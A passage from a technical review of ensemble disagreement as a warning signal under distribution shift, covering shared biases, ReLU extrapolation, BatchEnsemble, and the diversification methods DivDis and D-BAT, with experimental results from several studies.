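An ensemble's members can share a large bias even on ordinary test data. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained an ensemble of ten networks to imitate a physics simulation of a car's bumper beam hitting a barrier. Chavare ran the simulation 90 times with different thicknesses for two steel parts, using 85 runs for training and five for testing. The networks had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data.

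For one point on the front of the beam, Chavare checked whether the simulated displacement at 101 moments fell within a band two standard deviations either side of the ensemble's mean. If the spread had matched the size of the errors, the band would have contained the simulated displacement about 95% of the time, but the average was 42%. On two of the five test runs, the band was only 2.4 and 3.7 millimetres wide and contained the simulated displacement at 5% and 6% of the moments.

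Nine of the ten members agreed closely and erred in the same direction. The tenth had trained badly, with a test error of 6.7% compared with about 2.5% for the others. On the remaining three runs, its different predictions widened the band to 10 or 11 millimetres, which then contained the true value about two thirds of the time. Much of the useful warning therefore came from a badly trained member that many engineers would have discarded.

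These errors were modest, since the beam moves by about 180 millimetres and the members' average error was below 3%. The test was also small, with five runs and one point on the beam. A single network with Monte Carlo dropout gave better estimates of its own error. This method runs the network many times, randomly switching off parts of it each time, and measures uncertainty by how much the predictions vary. Its uncertainty band contained the true value at every moment in all five runs, but the band was wider, at about 14 millimetres, and the network's predictions were less accurate than the ensemble's.

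### Every run finds the same easy rule

Chavare attributes the agreement to the problem being smooth and having only two design variables, which led nearly all the members to equivalent solutions. Members can differ more on complicated problems, but training can still lead them all to the same rule if that rule is easier to learn than the alternatives. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

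A classifier that adds up two pieces of evidence shows how this can happen. Suppose the background of a picture has strength 5, because it fills most of the frame, and the animal has strength 1. With positive numbers for cow and negative numbers for camel, a cow on grass is (5, 1) and a camel on sand is (−5, −1). The classifier multiplies each number by an adjustable weight and answers "cow" if the total is positive.

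Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its evidence, so the weight on the background grows five times as fast as the weight on the animal. After some training, the two weights are close to 5c and c, for some positive number c. A cow in the desert is represented as (−5, 1), so its total is about −25c + c = −24c, and the classifier labels it "camel".

Different random starting values add a small fixed amount to each weight, but training soon makes this amount unimportant. Five runs therefore produce slightly different totals for the cow in the desert, all negative. A rule based only on the animal also fits the training data perfectly, and so belongs to the version space, but none of the runs learns a rule close to it. Once the classifier is confident and correct on every training picture, almost no error is left to push the weights towards the animal.

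Deep networks are not simple sums, so this example illustrates the mechanism but does not prove that it applies in every case. It plausibly explains why the CoinRun agents ran past the coin with every random seed. Diversification tries to remove this cause of agreement by penalizing ensemble members that rely on the same rule.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Members can also agree because their shared architecture can extrapolate beyond the training data in only one way. Many networks consist of ReLU units, each of which outputs zero up to some point and a straight line after it. The output of a network with one input and one layer of these units is therefore a chain of straight segments. Training places the bends where the data curve, and beyond the last bend the output is a straight line.

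*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews two earlier results on how ReLU networks behave far from their training data. Hein and colleagues showed in 2019 that these networks can give arbitrarily confident predictions there. Xu and colleagues proved in 2021 that these networks become linear along any direction from the origin, so they cannot follow most curved functions beyond the range of the training data.

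Suppose three ensemble members learn x² from inputs between −3 and 3. All three are accurate near x = 3, where the curve has height 9 and slope 6, and beyond it they extrapolate in straight lines with slopes of 5.8, 6.0 and 6.2. At x = 10 they predict 49.6, 51.0 and 52.4. The true value is 100, so their mean is off by 49, but their standard deviation is only about 1.1. This spread grows with distance from the training range, so it may still be large enough to trigger an alarm, even though it greatly understates the error.

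Classifiers can be worse in this respect because they turn scores into probabilities. Suppose two members compute scores for "cow" of 0.5x and 1.5x, and the logistic function converts them into probabilities. At x = 2 the members give "cow" about 73% and 95%. At x = 20 both give it more than 99.99%. The gap between their scores has grown tenfold, but their probabilities have become almost identical. The disagreement score therefore falls as the input becomes more unusual, even if "cow" is wrong.

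Networks with other kinds of unit extrapolate differently, but ensemble members may still agree. Rocha and colleagues found that networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both ends, flattened out when they had to extrapolate x². They also cite research by Kang and colleagues, who found that networks with high-dimensional inputs tend to fall back towards a constant prediction, roughly the best one possible without using the input. Members trained on the same data would fall back to similar constants and agree. For a classifier with balanced classes, that constant would be close to equal probabilities, so a monitor of average confidence could still raise an alarm when a monitor of disagreement did not.

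Extrapolating in straight lines gives correct answers when the true function is made of straight pieces. For example, a ReLU network that learns the absolute value |x| from an interval around zero can extend it almost perfectly. Agreement beyond the data therefore doesn't show whether the ensemble members have learned the right rule or only extrapolate in the same way, and developers need independent knowledge of the problem to tell.

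### How large the disagreement was in two experiments

Rocha and colleagues compared an ensemble's error with its members' disagreement on the function sin(x² + y²), which forms rings around the origin. They trained networks on 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin and tested them at distances from 2.2 to 4. The function always lies between −1 and 1, but the error of a six-member ensemble was above 4. The members' disagreement was only about 0.23 times that error.

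Despite that ratio, a tripwire would probably have fired on many of the distant inputs, because it compares disagreement on a new input with disagreement on ordinary inputs, not with the unknown error. The members' average disagreement at the new distances was at least 0.57. A ReLU network trained on the same function had a training loss of 0.00029, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 if the loss is a mean squared error. Members that accurate could hardly have differed by 0.57 on ordinary inputs. Rocha and colleagues report no alarm threshold that would settle this.

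The other experiment used the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the centre. At unseen distances, an ensemble of ordinary ReLU networks had an error of 2.42, but its disagreement was only about 0.22, or 9% of the error. All the members extended their lines in the same direction. Rocha and colleagues also tried networks that compute r exactly and learn only how the answer depends on it. These stayed accurate at unseen angles, with an error below 0.05. At unseen distances their error was 4.88, and their disagreement was again an unreliable sign of the error.

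Their results also show that disagreement is a poor guide to whether the training data determine an answer. The ring pattern repeats each time x² + y² increases by 2π, so anyone who knows this can work out the answers to 56.3% of the distant test points from the range the training data cover. The ensemble disagreed more on these points (0.78) than on the rest (0.57), so a tripwire based on disagreement would tend to refuse them first.

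A search through mathematical formulas recovered the exact function from the training data and predicted the values at these points almost perfectly. But Rocha and colleagues had included the sine function among the building blocks. Without it, the search returned a wrong formula, although the poor fit to the training data showed that it was wrong. As with the vaccine store, an answer far from the data can be certain only if somebody has allowed for the right kind of rule.

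### Lost features and shared parts

A network processes an input in stages, and each stage may discard some of the information it receives. If two inputs produce the same numbers at some stage, all later stages treat them identically. Suppose a classifier reduces every picture to its background colour. A cow and a camel in the same desert then produce the same internal numbers, and the later layers cannot distinguish them, however varied those layers are. Training does not push a network to preserve information that never improves its answers, so an agent in CoinRun may form no separate representation of the coin.

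Separately trained members can all lose the same feature, depending on details of training. Suppose one input comes from a warning light that never came on in the training data. Its value was always zero, so the error never changed the weights attached to it. If these weights keep their random starting values, the members will react differently when the light first comes on, and their disagreement will be a useful alarm. However, many developers use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step. If each step removes 0.01% of a weight and nothing else changes it, less than 0.005% of its starting value remains after 100,000 steps, so the members will all ignore the light.

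This also limits some alternatives to ensembles. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. They measured distance between features extracted by a neural network. They point out that if the network maps an unfamiliar input to features already common in the training data, the Gaussian process can't detect that the input is unfamiliar.

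When the members share parts of one network, a feature that is missing from the shared part is missing for all of them. DivDis has this weakness because its heads share a network. BatchEnsemble, a method designed to make ensembles cheap, goes further. For each layer it trains one weight matrix W and gives member i the matrix

Wᵢ = W ∘ rᵢsᵢᵀ,

where rᵢ and sᵢ are lists of numbers belonging to that member and ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate members need 4 million weights, but BatchEnsemble needs only 1,008,000.

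Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, found that these savings removed nearly all the disagreement. They trained four members on handwritten digits and compared their answers on ordinary digits, distorted digits and unrelated images. The BatchEnsemble members gave nearly identical answers in all three cases, while separately trained networks disagreed substantially. A tripwire on such an ensemble therefore mostly compares a model with itself. Zamyatin and colleagues note that BatchEnsemble's inventors reported better accuracy with larger networks and longer training but did not measure how much the members differed.

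A common starting point can have a similar effect even if the members have separate weights. Developers often fine-tune a large pretrained model, which means training it further on a specific task. *Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025) reports that copies fine-tuned from one model tend to settle in the same loss basin, a region of similar weight settings that all fit the data well. Ensembles of such copies improve on a single model much less than ensembles of networks trained from scratch do.

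Zhou and colleagues suggest pairing a large model with a much smaller one that has its own pretraining. This improved accuracy and confidence estimates on image benchmarks for only 10–20% more computation. Separate pretraining removes the common starting point, but the two models may still have learned the same easy rule from similar data. (Language models often share pretraining data too.)

### When the correct answer changes

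Disagreement gives no warning if the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose the manufacturer in the vaccine example changes the formula, and the vaccine now spoils at 5 degrees instead of 8. Deliveries still arrive at the same temperatures. The members base their answers on temperature alone, so they answer as they did before the change, and spoiled deliveries at 6 degrees pass without an alarm.

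Disagreement depends only on the input, so its distribution cannot change unless the distribution of inputs does. A tripwire that fired on 1% of deliveries before the new formula will still fire on 1% afterwards. Adding more members to the ensemble, or more varied ones, cannot help. The store can learn of the change only from new labels or from the manufacturer.

### What more members can add

When shared errors have other causes, a larger ensemble may include a member that disagrees with the rest. The earlier formula, (1 − p)ᵏ, gives the chance that none of k independently trained members disagrees, where p is now the fraction of training runs that would produce a disagreeing model on the input. If p is 0.01, this chance is 95% with five members, and reducing it to 5% takes about 300. For small values of p, reducing it to 5% takes about 3/p members.

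In the crash study, one of ten training runs gave clearly different predictions. If this were the true rate, an ensemble of five would contain no such member 59% of the time. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single unusual run.

With 300 members and p = 0.01, about three members disagree with the rest on average. This 1% split would probably fall below a threshold set to limit false alarms. Adding members makes the estimate of p more precise but doesn't increase p.

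The value of p also differs between inputs. Suppose that half of all training runs would dissent on half of the inputs an ensemble gets wrong, and that none would dissent on the rest. Five members would then all agree on 51.6% of these inputs, and ten members on 50.05%. Doubling the ensemble would barely help, because nearly all the undetected errors are on inputs where p is zero.

Results from image benchmarks are consistent with this pattern. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), going from five members to ten raised one ensemble method's scores for detecting unfamiliar images by 0.007 to 0.010 on five image sets. The five-member scores ranged from 0.879 to 0.943, which left room for improvement. These averages cannot show why the ensembles missed the remaining images, but they give little reason to expect that a few more members would detect them.

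### Which shifts ordinary ensembles catch

Ordinary deep ensembles often perform better than methods that need less computation, despite these weaknesses. Zamyatin and colleagues compared four methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tested the networks on ordinary photographs, on heavily corrupted versions (with blur or fog, for example), and on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes.

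| | One network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary photographs | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| Accuracy, corrupted photographs | 55.8% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 54.7% |
| Calibration error, ordinary | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| Calibration error, corrupted | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.206 | 0.308 |
| Disagreement, ordinary | none | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.002 |
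| Disagreement, corrupted | none | 0.088 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| AUROC, house numbers | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.924 | 0.888 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input receives a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The disagreement score is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of ensemble member.

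The deep ensemble had the best results on every measure of warning quality, and only Monte Carlo dropout was slightly more accurate on corrupted photographs. But corruption raised the ensemble's calibration error from 0.007 to 0.206. If that gap consisted entirely of overconfidence, the ensemble was about 78% confident on average but right only 57.5% of the time. Its disagreement rose almost fivefold, while its error rate rose almost ninefold, from 4.8% to 42.5%, so developers who used disagreement to estimate the damage would probably have underestimated it.

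Tangsali and colleagues found a similar lag in an engineering task. They trained five networks to predict the air pressure and friction on the surface of fastback cars, which have a sloping rear. They tested the networks on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks and 100 estate cars. Notchbacks are fairly similar to fastbacks, while estates have a much blunter rear.

| Shift from fastbacks | Growth in pressure spread | Growth in pressure error | AUROC |
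|---|---|---|---|
| To notchbacks | 0.7% | 3.7% | 0.562 |
| To estate cars | 10.8% | 34.6% | 0.883 |

The ensemble could not reliably distinguish notchbacks from fastbacks, since the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC included chance. This mattered little because the pressure predictions were almost as accurate as before. The ensemble detected estate cars far better than the Gaussian process (0.719) and Monte Carlo dropout (0.650) did, although its spread grew much less than its error.

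The study also shows that developers can correct part of the understatement. The ensemble's intended 95% intervals contained only 68% of the true values for fastbacks. Tangsali and colleagues widened the intervals by factors calculated from 100 other fastbacks. The wider intervals contained about 95% of the true values for all three body styles, including the two not used to calculate the factors. The correction works only if the ratio of error to spread stays roughly stable after the shift. In the crash study, the members' shared error could differ even where their spread was the same.

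Five members also give a noisy estimate of spread. For independent members with normally distributed predictions, Tangsali and colleagues put the typical error in the estimated standard deviation at about 35%. A threshold on a single prediction has to allow for this noise. Averaging the spread over a whole car or a batch of inputs can reduce it.

Agreement between models can be very informative about their performance on a batch of inputs. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests methods that predict, without labels, how well models will perform on shifted data. Predictions based on agreement had a rank correlation with actual performance of 0.926 on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, and 0.979 on RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order is exactly right.

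The original theory behind this method assumes that the models' confidence matches their accuracy. *ODP-Bench* found that this assumption failed badly on both shifted sets, though the ranking still worked. But a method can rank performance correctly while overestimating it in every case. If agreement suggested accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% when the true accuracies were 60%, 50% and 40%, the rank correlation would be perfect.

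For agents that learn from rewards, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) likewise notes that disagreement often increases where training data are sparse or the environment starts to respond differently. It treats disagreement as an indirect sign of uncertainty, not a complete measure of abnormality.

Ordinary ensembles therefore seem best at catching shifts that change many features at once, such as heavy corruption, a new type of image or a very different car body. A cow in the desert is harder to catch because the cow and the desert are each familiar and only the combination is new. Members that all rely on the background can classify the image as confidently as any training picture. Neither the corrupted photographs nor the house numbers test this kind of shift.

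### Whether disagreement adds anything to one model's confidence

A larger single network might give the same warnings as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues tested this with ensembles of image classifiers on several shifted test sets. They divided the ensemble's total uncertainty into disagreement and the average uncertainty of the individual members:

U(f̄) = Σ Var(pᶜ) + (1/M) Σ U(fᵢ), where U(f) = 1 − Σ (pᶜ)².

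Here pᶜ is the probability a model assigns to class c. The first sum is over classes, and each term is the variance of the members' probabilities for that class. U is zero when a model puts all its probability on one class, and it grows as the model spreads its probability over more classes.

Disagreement was higher on the shifted images. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, the difference in disagreement shrank to at most a few percentage points. Disagreement had risen mainly because the shifted sets contained more images on which each member was already unsure, and a monitor could have detected this from the members' own confidence.

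In one comparison, an ensemble of four networks and a single larger network with almost the same overall score improved on a small network for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary photographs and 0.76 on a newly collected set. The ensembles tested were also no more accurate on shifted data than single models with equal accuracy on ordinary data, even when their members had different architectures.

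This is consistent with the better results that Zamyatin and colleagues obtained with deep ensembles, because they compared each ensemble with a single network the size of one member. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembling a convenient way to improve performance, since training one larger model to match an ensemble is not always easy, but they warn against assuming that ensemble diversity reliably measures uncertainty under distribution shift.

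The finding seriously challenges the use of disagreement as a warning, but it may not apply to every shift. Members can each be confident of conflicting answers, and then only their disagreement gives a warning. If the shifted images had produced many more of these conflicts, members would have disagreed more on them than on unshifted images with the same average uncertainty. Abe and colleagues found hardly any extra disagreement, but their shifted sets mostly contained new or corrupted photographs of the same classes. They did not test a shift that deliberately separates two features that always occurred together in training.

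The limitation may also come from how ordinary training selects the ensemble's members. Abe and colleagues found that exact Bayesian inference, which weighs all the candidate rules instead of a few trained networks, produced more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs even after a similar adjustment.

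## Experiments on ensembles trained to disagree, when the expected data were wrong

Diversification trains the models in an ensemble to disagree only on inputs that the developers have collected. The most relevant experiments for unforeseen shift are therefore those that tested the ensemble on inputs different from the collected ones.

### The DivDis objective

DivDis, the two-stage method from Lee and colleagues, trains its heads to minimize

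Σᵢ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ),

where the middle sum runs over pairs of heads and the developers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂. L_fit is a head's ordinary classification loss on the labelled training data. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled target data:

L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) ).

Here p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) is how often each pair of answers occurs, and p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) is how often it would occur if the heads answered independently. Suppose the target data consist of 100 pictures, 25 for each combination of cow or camel with grass or sand. A head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background agree on 50 of them, and one head's answer gives no information about the other's, so L_MI is zero. Two heads that both use the background agree on all 100, and L_MI is at its maximum, one bit.

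The last term, L_reg(fᵢ) = KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) ), compares how often a head gives each answer on the target data with an expected frequency, p(y). Without this term, a head could fit the training data and then answer "cow" to every target picture. A constant answer has no mutual information with anything, so L_MI would not penalize it. Developers usually set p(y) to the label frequencies in the labelled data, which assumes cows and camels will be about as common after deployment as before. Lee and colleagues found the results were not very sensitive to this choice.

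Rewarding the heads for giving opposite answers would not ensure that they use different features, because two heads can disagree on every target picture while relying on the same feature. If one head answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, and the other answers "camel" for grass and "cow" for sand, neither has learned anything about animals. Mutual information is as high for two heads that always differ as for two that always agree, since each answer determines the other, so the objective penalizes both cases.

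### Results with suitable target data

The Waterbirds benchmark shows waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Lee and colleagues removed every picture with a mismatched bird and background from the labelled data, so that either one predicted the label equally well, but kept such pictures in the unlabelled target data. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using target labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%, because neither had learned a good rule. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%.

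With 4 labelled target examples, DivDis also outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. One method added its labelled examples to ordinary training, and the other used them to retrain only the last layer of an already trained network.

A toy problem with three input features shows the objective's effect more directly. Independently trained models all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three, while the DivDis heads relied on different ones. DivDis did less well on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour and gender are imperfectly correlated. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, against 81.1% for a rival method tuned with group labels. Without those labels for tuning, the rival fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

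### Colour, texture and shape

In these experiments, the target data contained the combinations on which the heads later had to differ. Suppose instead that colour, texture and shape each have a version A and a version B, and that every labelled training object has either all three in version A or all three in version B. The developers think colour may be misleading, so they collect unlabelled objects whose colour and shape vary separately. They don't consider texture, which still matches shape in every object they collect.

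One head learns colour and the other texture. Both fit the labels, and their answers on the target data are independent, so the objective is as low as it can be. If the correct rule is shape, the heads behave as follows. (Swapping A and B throughout gives the other four cases.)

| Colour | Texture | Shape | Where it occurs | Colour head | Texture head | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | Training and target data | A | A | Correct, no alarm |
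| A | B | B | Target data | A | B | Alarm |
| A | B | A | Only after deployment | A | B | Alarm |
| A | A | B | Only after deployment | A | A | Shared error, no alarm |

The method succeeds in the third row, because the heads disagree about a combination that nobody collected. In the fourth row the heads give the same wrong answer, and the developers could not have foreseen this from their data. Labelling some target objects would not help either. Texture gives the right answer for all of them, so the developers would conclude that the texture head had found the correct rule.

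A third head that used shape would solve the problem, but the objective discourages such a head. The shape head and the texture head always agree on the target data, so their mutual information is one bit, the same as for two identical heads. Diversification can only distinguish rules that make different predictions on some of the collected inputs.

### D-BAT and unlabelled data from elsewhere

D-BAT, a related method, comes from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*. It uses separate networks instead of heads and trains them one after another. The first network trains in the ordinary way. The second minimizes its loss on the labelled data plus α times an agreement penalty, which for each unlabelled input is

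A = −log( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ),

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to class 0, and so on. The sum in brackets is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the two networks differ. If both give "cow" 99%, that chance is about 2% and the penalty is 3.9. If the second network gives "cow" 1% instead, the penalty falls to 0.02. D-BAT therefore asks for the outright opposition that DivDis avoids, and relies on the labelled data to rule out a network that simply reverses the first one's answers.

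Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case. Two features, such as colour and shape, always match in training, and the first network has learned colour. If the unlabelled data consist of inputs on which colour and shape conflict, a second network that minimizes the objective uses shape alone. The proof depends on having these conflicting inputs in the unlabelled data.

They then tested what happens when the unlabelled data come from a different source than the test data. In the coloured digits, colour and shape both predict the label in training. The two "dominoes" sets join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a second picture, of clothing or a vehicle, and the second picture determines the correct answer. Camelyon17 contains tissue images for detecting tumours, with training and test images from different hospitals. The table gives the test accuracy of a single network.

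| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data from the test distribution | D-BAT, unlabelled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% (27.1% with five digits) | 90.2% | 90.1% (five digits) |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

Much of the benefit remained, though for digits with vehicles the gain over ordinary training fell from 23 points to 8. On Office-Home, which contains photographs and drawings of household objects, D-BAT made little difference to a single network with either kind of unlabelled data. DivDis had comparable success on Camelyon17, reaching 90.4% even though Lee and colleagues took their unlabelled images from the benchmark's validation set, which comes from a different hospital than the test set.

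These results show that disagreement can carry over to new objects and new hospitals. But in the three artificial sets, the developers had foreseen which correlation would fail, and only the objects were unexpected. The "elsewhere" data for the coloured digits were other digits in random colours, and those for the vehicles were frogs, cats and other pictures joined to a random 0 or 1. None of the three artificial tests covers a case like the colour, texture and shape example, where the collected data leave one correlation intact. Camelyon17 is better evidence about unforeseen shifts because nobody designed the difference between its hospitals, although the developers knew that the hospital would change.

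Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that a bad choice of unlabelled data can introduce a new shortcut. Suppose the labelled pictures of cows and camels come from one camera and the unlabelled ones from another. The second network could classify the first camera's pictures by background and apply the opposite rule to the second camera's. It would fit the labels and disagree with the first network on all the unlabelled data without learning anything about animals. If the first camera later took a picture of a cow in the desert, both networks would label it a camel.

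### When the mix of unlabelled data changes

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of what happens as the unlabelled data become less suitable. It describes the data by a spurious ratio r, the share of unlabelled inputs on which the misleading feature still gives the right answer. For cows and camels, r is 1 if every animal stands on its usual background, 0 if every background is the wrong one, and 0.5 if the background is unrelated to the animal.

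The two objectives favour different values of r. With equal numbers of cows and camels, and of grass and sand backgrounds, an animal classifier and a background classifier would compare as follows:

| r | Share of inputs on which they disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 bit |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.19 bits |
| 1 | 0% | 1 bit |

D-BAT's objective rewards complete disagreement, so it favours this pair of classifiers at r = 0. DivDis's objective rewards independence, so it favours the pair at r = 0.5. At r = 1 the two classifiers give identical answers on all the collected data, so neither objective can separate them.

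Benoit and colleagues confirmed this on the digit-and-vehicle pictures. Each method had its own best ratio, lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy at other ratios, and fell towards chance accuracy as r approached 1. Choosing the best weight for the disagreement term at each ratio did not change the pattern.

The losses were smaller on CelebA, where hair colour was the label and gender was the misleading feature. Here Benoit and colleagues used a version of DivDis that trains its heads one after another, as D-BAT does.

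| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| DivDis, sequential | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

On these more realistic pictures, a mix that suited the other method lowered average accuracy by only one or two points, while data without any counterexamples lowered it by 10 to 13 points. For a shift that nobody foresaw, r = 1 is the natural case, since inputs collected before the shift will mostly follow the old pattern.

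The study reports accuracy rather than alarms, but we can work out how a tripwire would behave on its two-dimensional toy problem. Points lie in a square, and the correct rule depends on horizontal position, but the first classifier has learned a misleading rule based on vertical position. If r = 0, sequential DivDis finds a second classifier with a diagonal boundary that mixes the two features. It disagrees with the first on half of the points where the misleading rule fails. Both classifiers are wrong in the same way on the other half, so a tripwire would miss half of the first classifier's errors.

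D-BAT has the opposite problem at r = 0.5. In theory, its second classifier reverses every prediction of the first, so a tripwire would fire on every input, including ordinary ones. Developers would notice this because the second classifier gets the training data wrong. They would get no such warning of the errors DivDis misses, because both of its classifiers fit the training data perfectly.

### The choice of network

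Results also depend heavily on the network that developers start from. Benoit and colleagues ran both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining, four of which are shown in the table. ResNet-50 and ViT are common designs for image networks, and DINO is a way of pretraining on images without labels. The figures are worst-group accuracies for Waterbirds, again with no mismatched pictures among the labelled data, and average accuracies for Office-Home.

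| Network | Waterbirds: ordinary / D-BAT / DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary / D-BAT / DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6 / 15.0 / 25.0% | 10.4 / 9.5 / 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | 30.1 / 67.7 / 70.5% | 58.3 / 58.2 / 55.9% |
| ViT, pretrained with labels | 33.1 / 57.2 / 22.7% | 75.9 / 79.2 / 70.7% |
| ViT, pretrained with DINO | 9.2 / 47.6 / 11.2% | 55.5 / 61.6 / 10.3% |

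No network was best on both datasets. On Waterbirds, diversification more than doubled the accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-50, but the ViT pretrained with labels did worse with DivDis than with ordinary training. On Office-Home, most of the variation came from pretraining, and diversification added at most a few points. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, was no guide to choosing a network, because the one that did best on it performed poorly on both tasks. Developers can find a suitable network by trial if they have labelled examples of the shift, but they have no such examples when the shift is unforeseen.

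In another experiment, which network performed better depended on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a task in which the labelled data contained two shortcuts. A simple network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) tended to learn one of them, and a ResNet-18 the other. They trained D-BAT on the same labelled data with two different unlabelled sets. When the unlabelled pictures always contradicted the MLP's shortcut but contradicted the ResNet's only half the time, the MLP reached 89.2% accuracy and the ResNet 56.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance. When they swapped the roles of the shortcuts, the MLP fell to 55.4% and the ResNet rose to 77.0%.

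Choosing good unlabelled data for D-BAT therefore requires knowing which shortcut the first network will learn. DivDis may have a similar dependence, which Benoit and colleagues expect but did not test.

### More members and more features

Adding heads did not appear to make the choice of data less critical in tests by Benoit and colleagues, even though one of many heads could happen to use the right feature. They used the second-best network for each method and dataset. Going from two heads to five lowered the best DivDis head's score from 49.4% to 48.4% on Waterbirds and from 55.9% to 53.1% on Office-Home. With as many as 64 heads, the Waterbirds results got worse, perhaps because the objective averages over all pairs of heads and no longer optimizes each pair well.

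More heads did help when there were more features to find. Lee and colleagues used collages of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle or other object from CIFAR. All four predicted the label in the training data but varied separately in the unlabelled data, so this was again a test with suitable target data. For each feature, the table gives the accuracy of the head that used it best.

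| Feature | Highest achievable | DivDis, 2 heads | DivDis, 4 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| House number | 89.7% | 66.5% | 75.1% |
| Clothing | 77.4% | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR picture | 68.7% | 51.5% | 53.4% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so DivDis barely found the hardest feature, even with four heads and suitable data. If the correct rule for a deployed system is also the hardest to learn, all the heads may miss it.

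A theorem in Benoit and colleagues shows why diversity alone can't guarantee a correct member. For certain numbers N of new inputs, there are 2N − 1 labellings such that any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none is right on more than half. With four new pictures, all of cows, one member could answer "camel" for all four, and six others could each answer "camel" for a different pair. Any two members would then agree on at most two pictures, and none would get more than two right. A flexible enough network could fit the training data and still give any of these seven sets of answers.

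These seven members would still be good at giving warnings. On each of the four pictures, four members answer "camel" and three answer "cow", so their disagreement would make the system ask for help every time. A diverse ensemble can therefore give warnings even if none of its members is accurate, and accuracy results may understate its value as a monitor. They can also overstate it, because real members learn rules that suit their architecture, not arbitrary labellings. On one CIFAR task, Benoit and colleagues found that two networks trained to reproduce one of the diversified rules agreed with each other on 81% or 82% of new images. Agreement was 83% for two networks trained on the correct rule and 63% for two trained on random answers. The diversified rules were thus about as natural for the network as the correct one, but their accuracy was only 57% to 60%.

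### Attempts to manage without target data

Some methods try to diversify an ensemble using only the labelled training data, without inputs from the deployment setting. Teney and colleagues proposed one in 2021 that compares input gradients, which measure how strongly a model's output responds to a small change in each part of the input. If two models respond to different parts of a picture, they probably use different features. The method penalizes models whose gradients align on the training examples.

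Lee and colleagues compared Teney's method with DivDis on the collages. On the original images, which were 16 pixels wide, 16 models trained with Teney's method scored 72.1% on house numbers, 64.6% on clothing and 58.4% on CIFAR pictures, similar to DivDis with four heads. With up to 96 models, they note, it did better than DivDis. These results are encouraging because the models had seen no picture in which the four parts conflicted. But when Lee and colleagues doubled the width of the images, their own implementation of the method learned to recognise only the handwritten digit and stayed near 50% on the other parts. On Waterbirds it scored 33.4%, no better than an ordinary ensemble. These comparisons come from the developers of DivDis, a competing method, although they first reproduced or exceeded most of the published results on the small images.

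A plausible explanation for the failure on larger images is that more pixels give two models more ways to respond to different pixels while using the same object. Pagliardini and colleagues also object that the method works on features from a fixed pretrained network, so it can't recover a feature that this network has discarded.

Another approach is to make the unlabelled data artificially. Pagliardini and colleagues searched near a training example for a small change that would make two models disagree. This worked for points on a plane, but they report that it does not work for deep networks with complex inputs. Such networks are so sensitive to tiny, meaningless changes that the search can nearly always make the models disagree, even when they have not learned different features.

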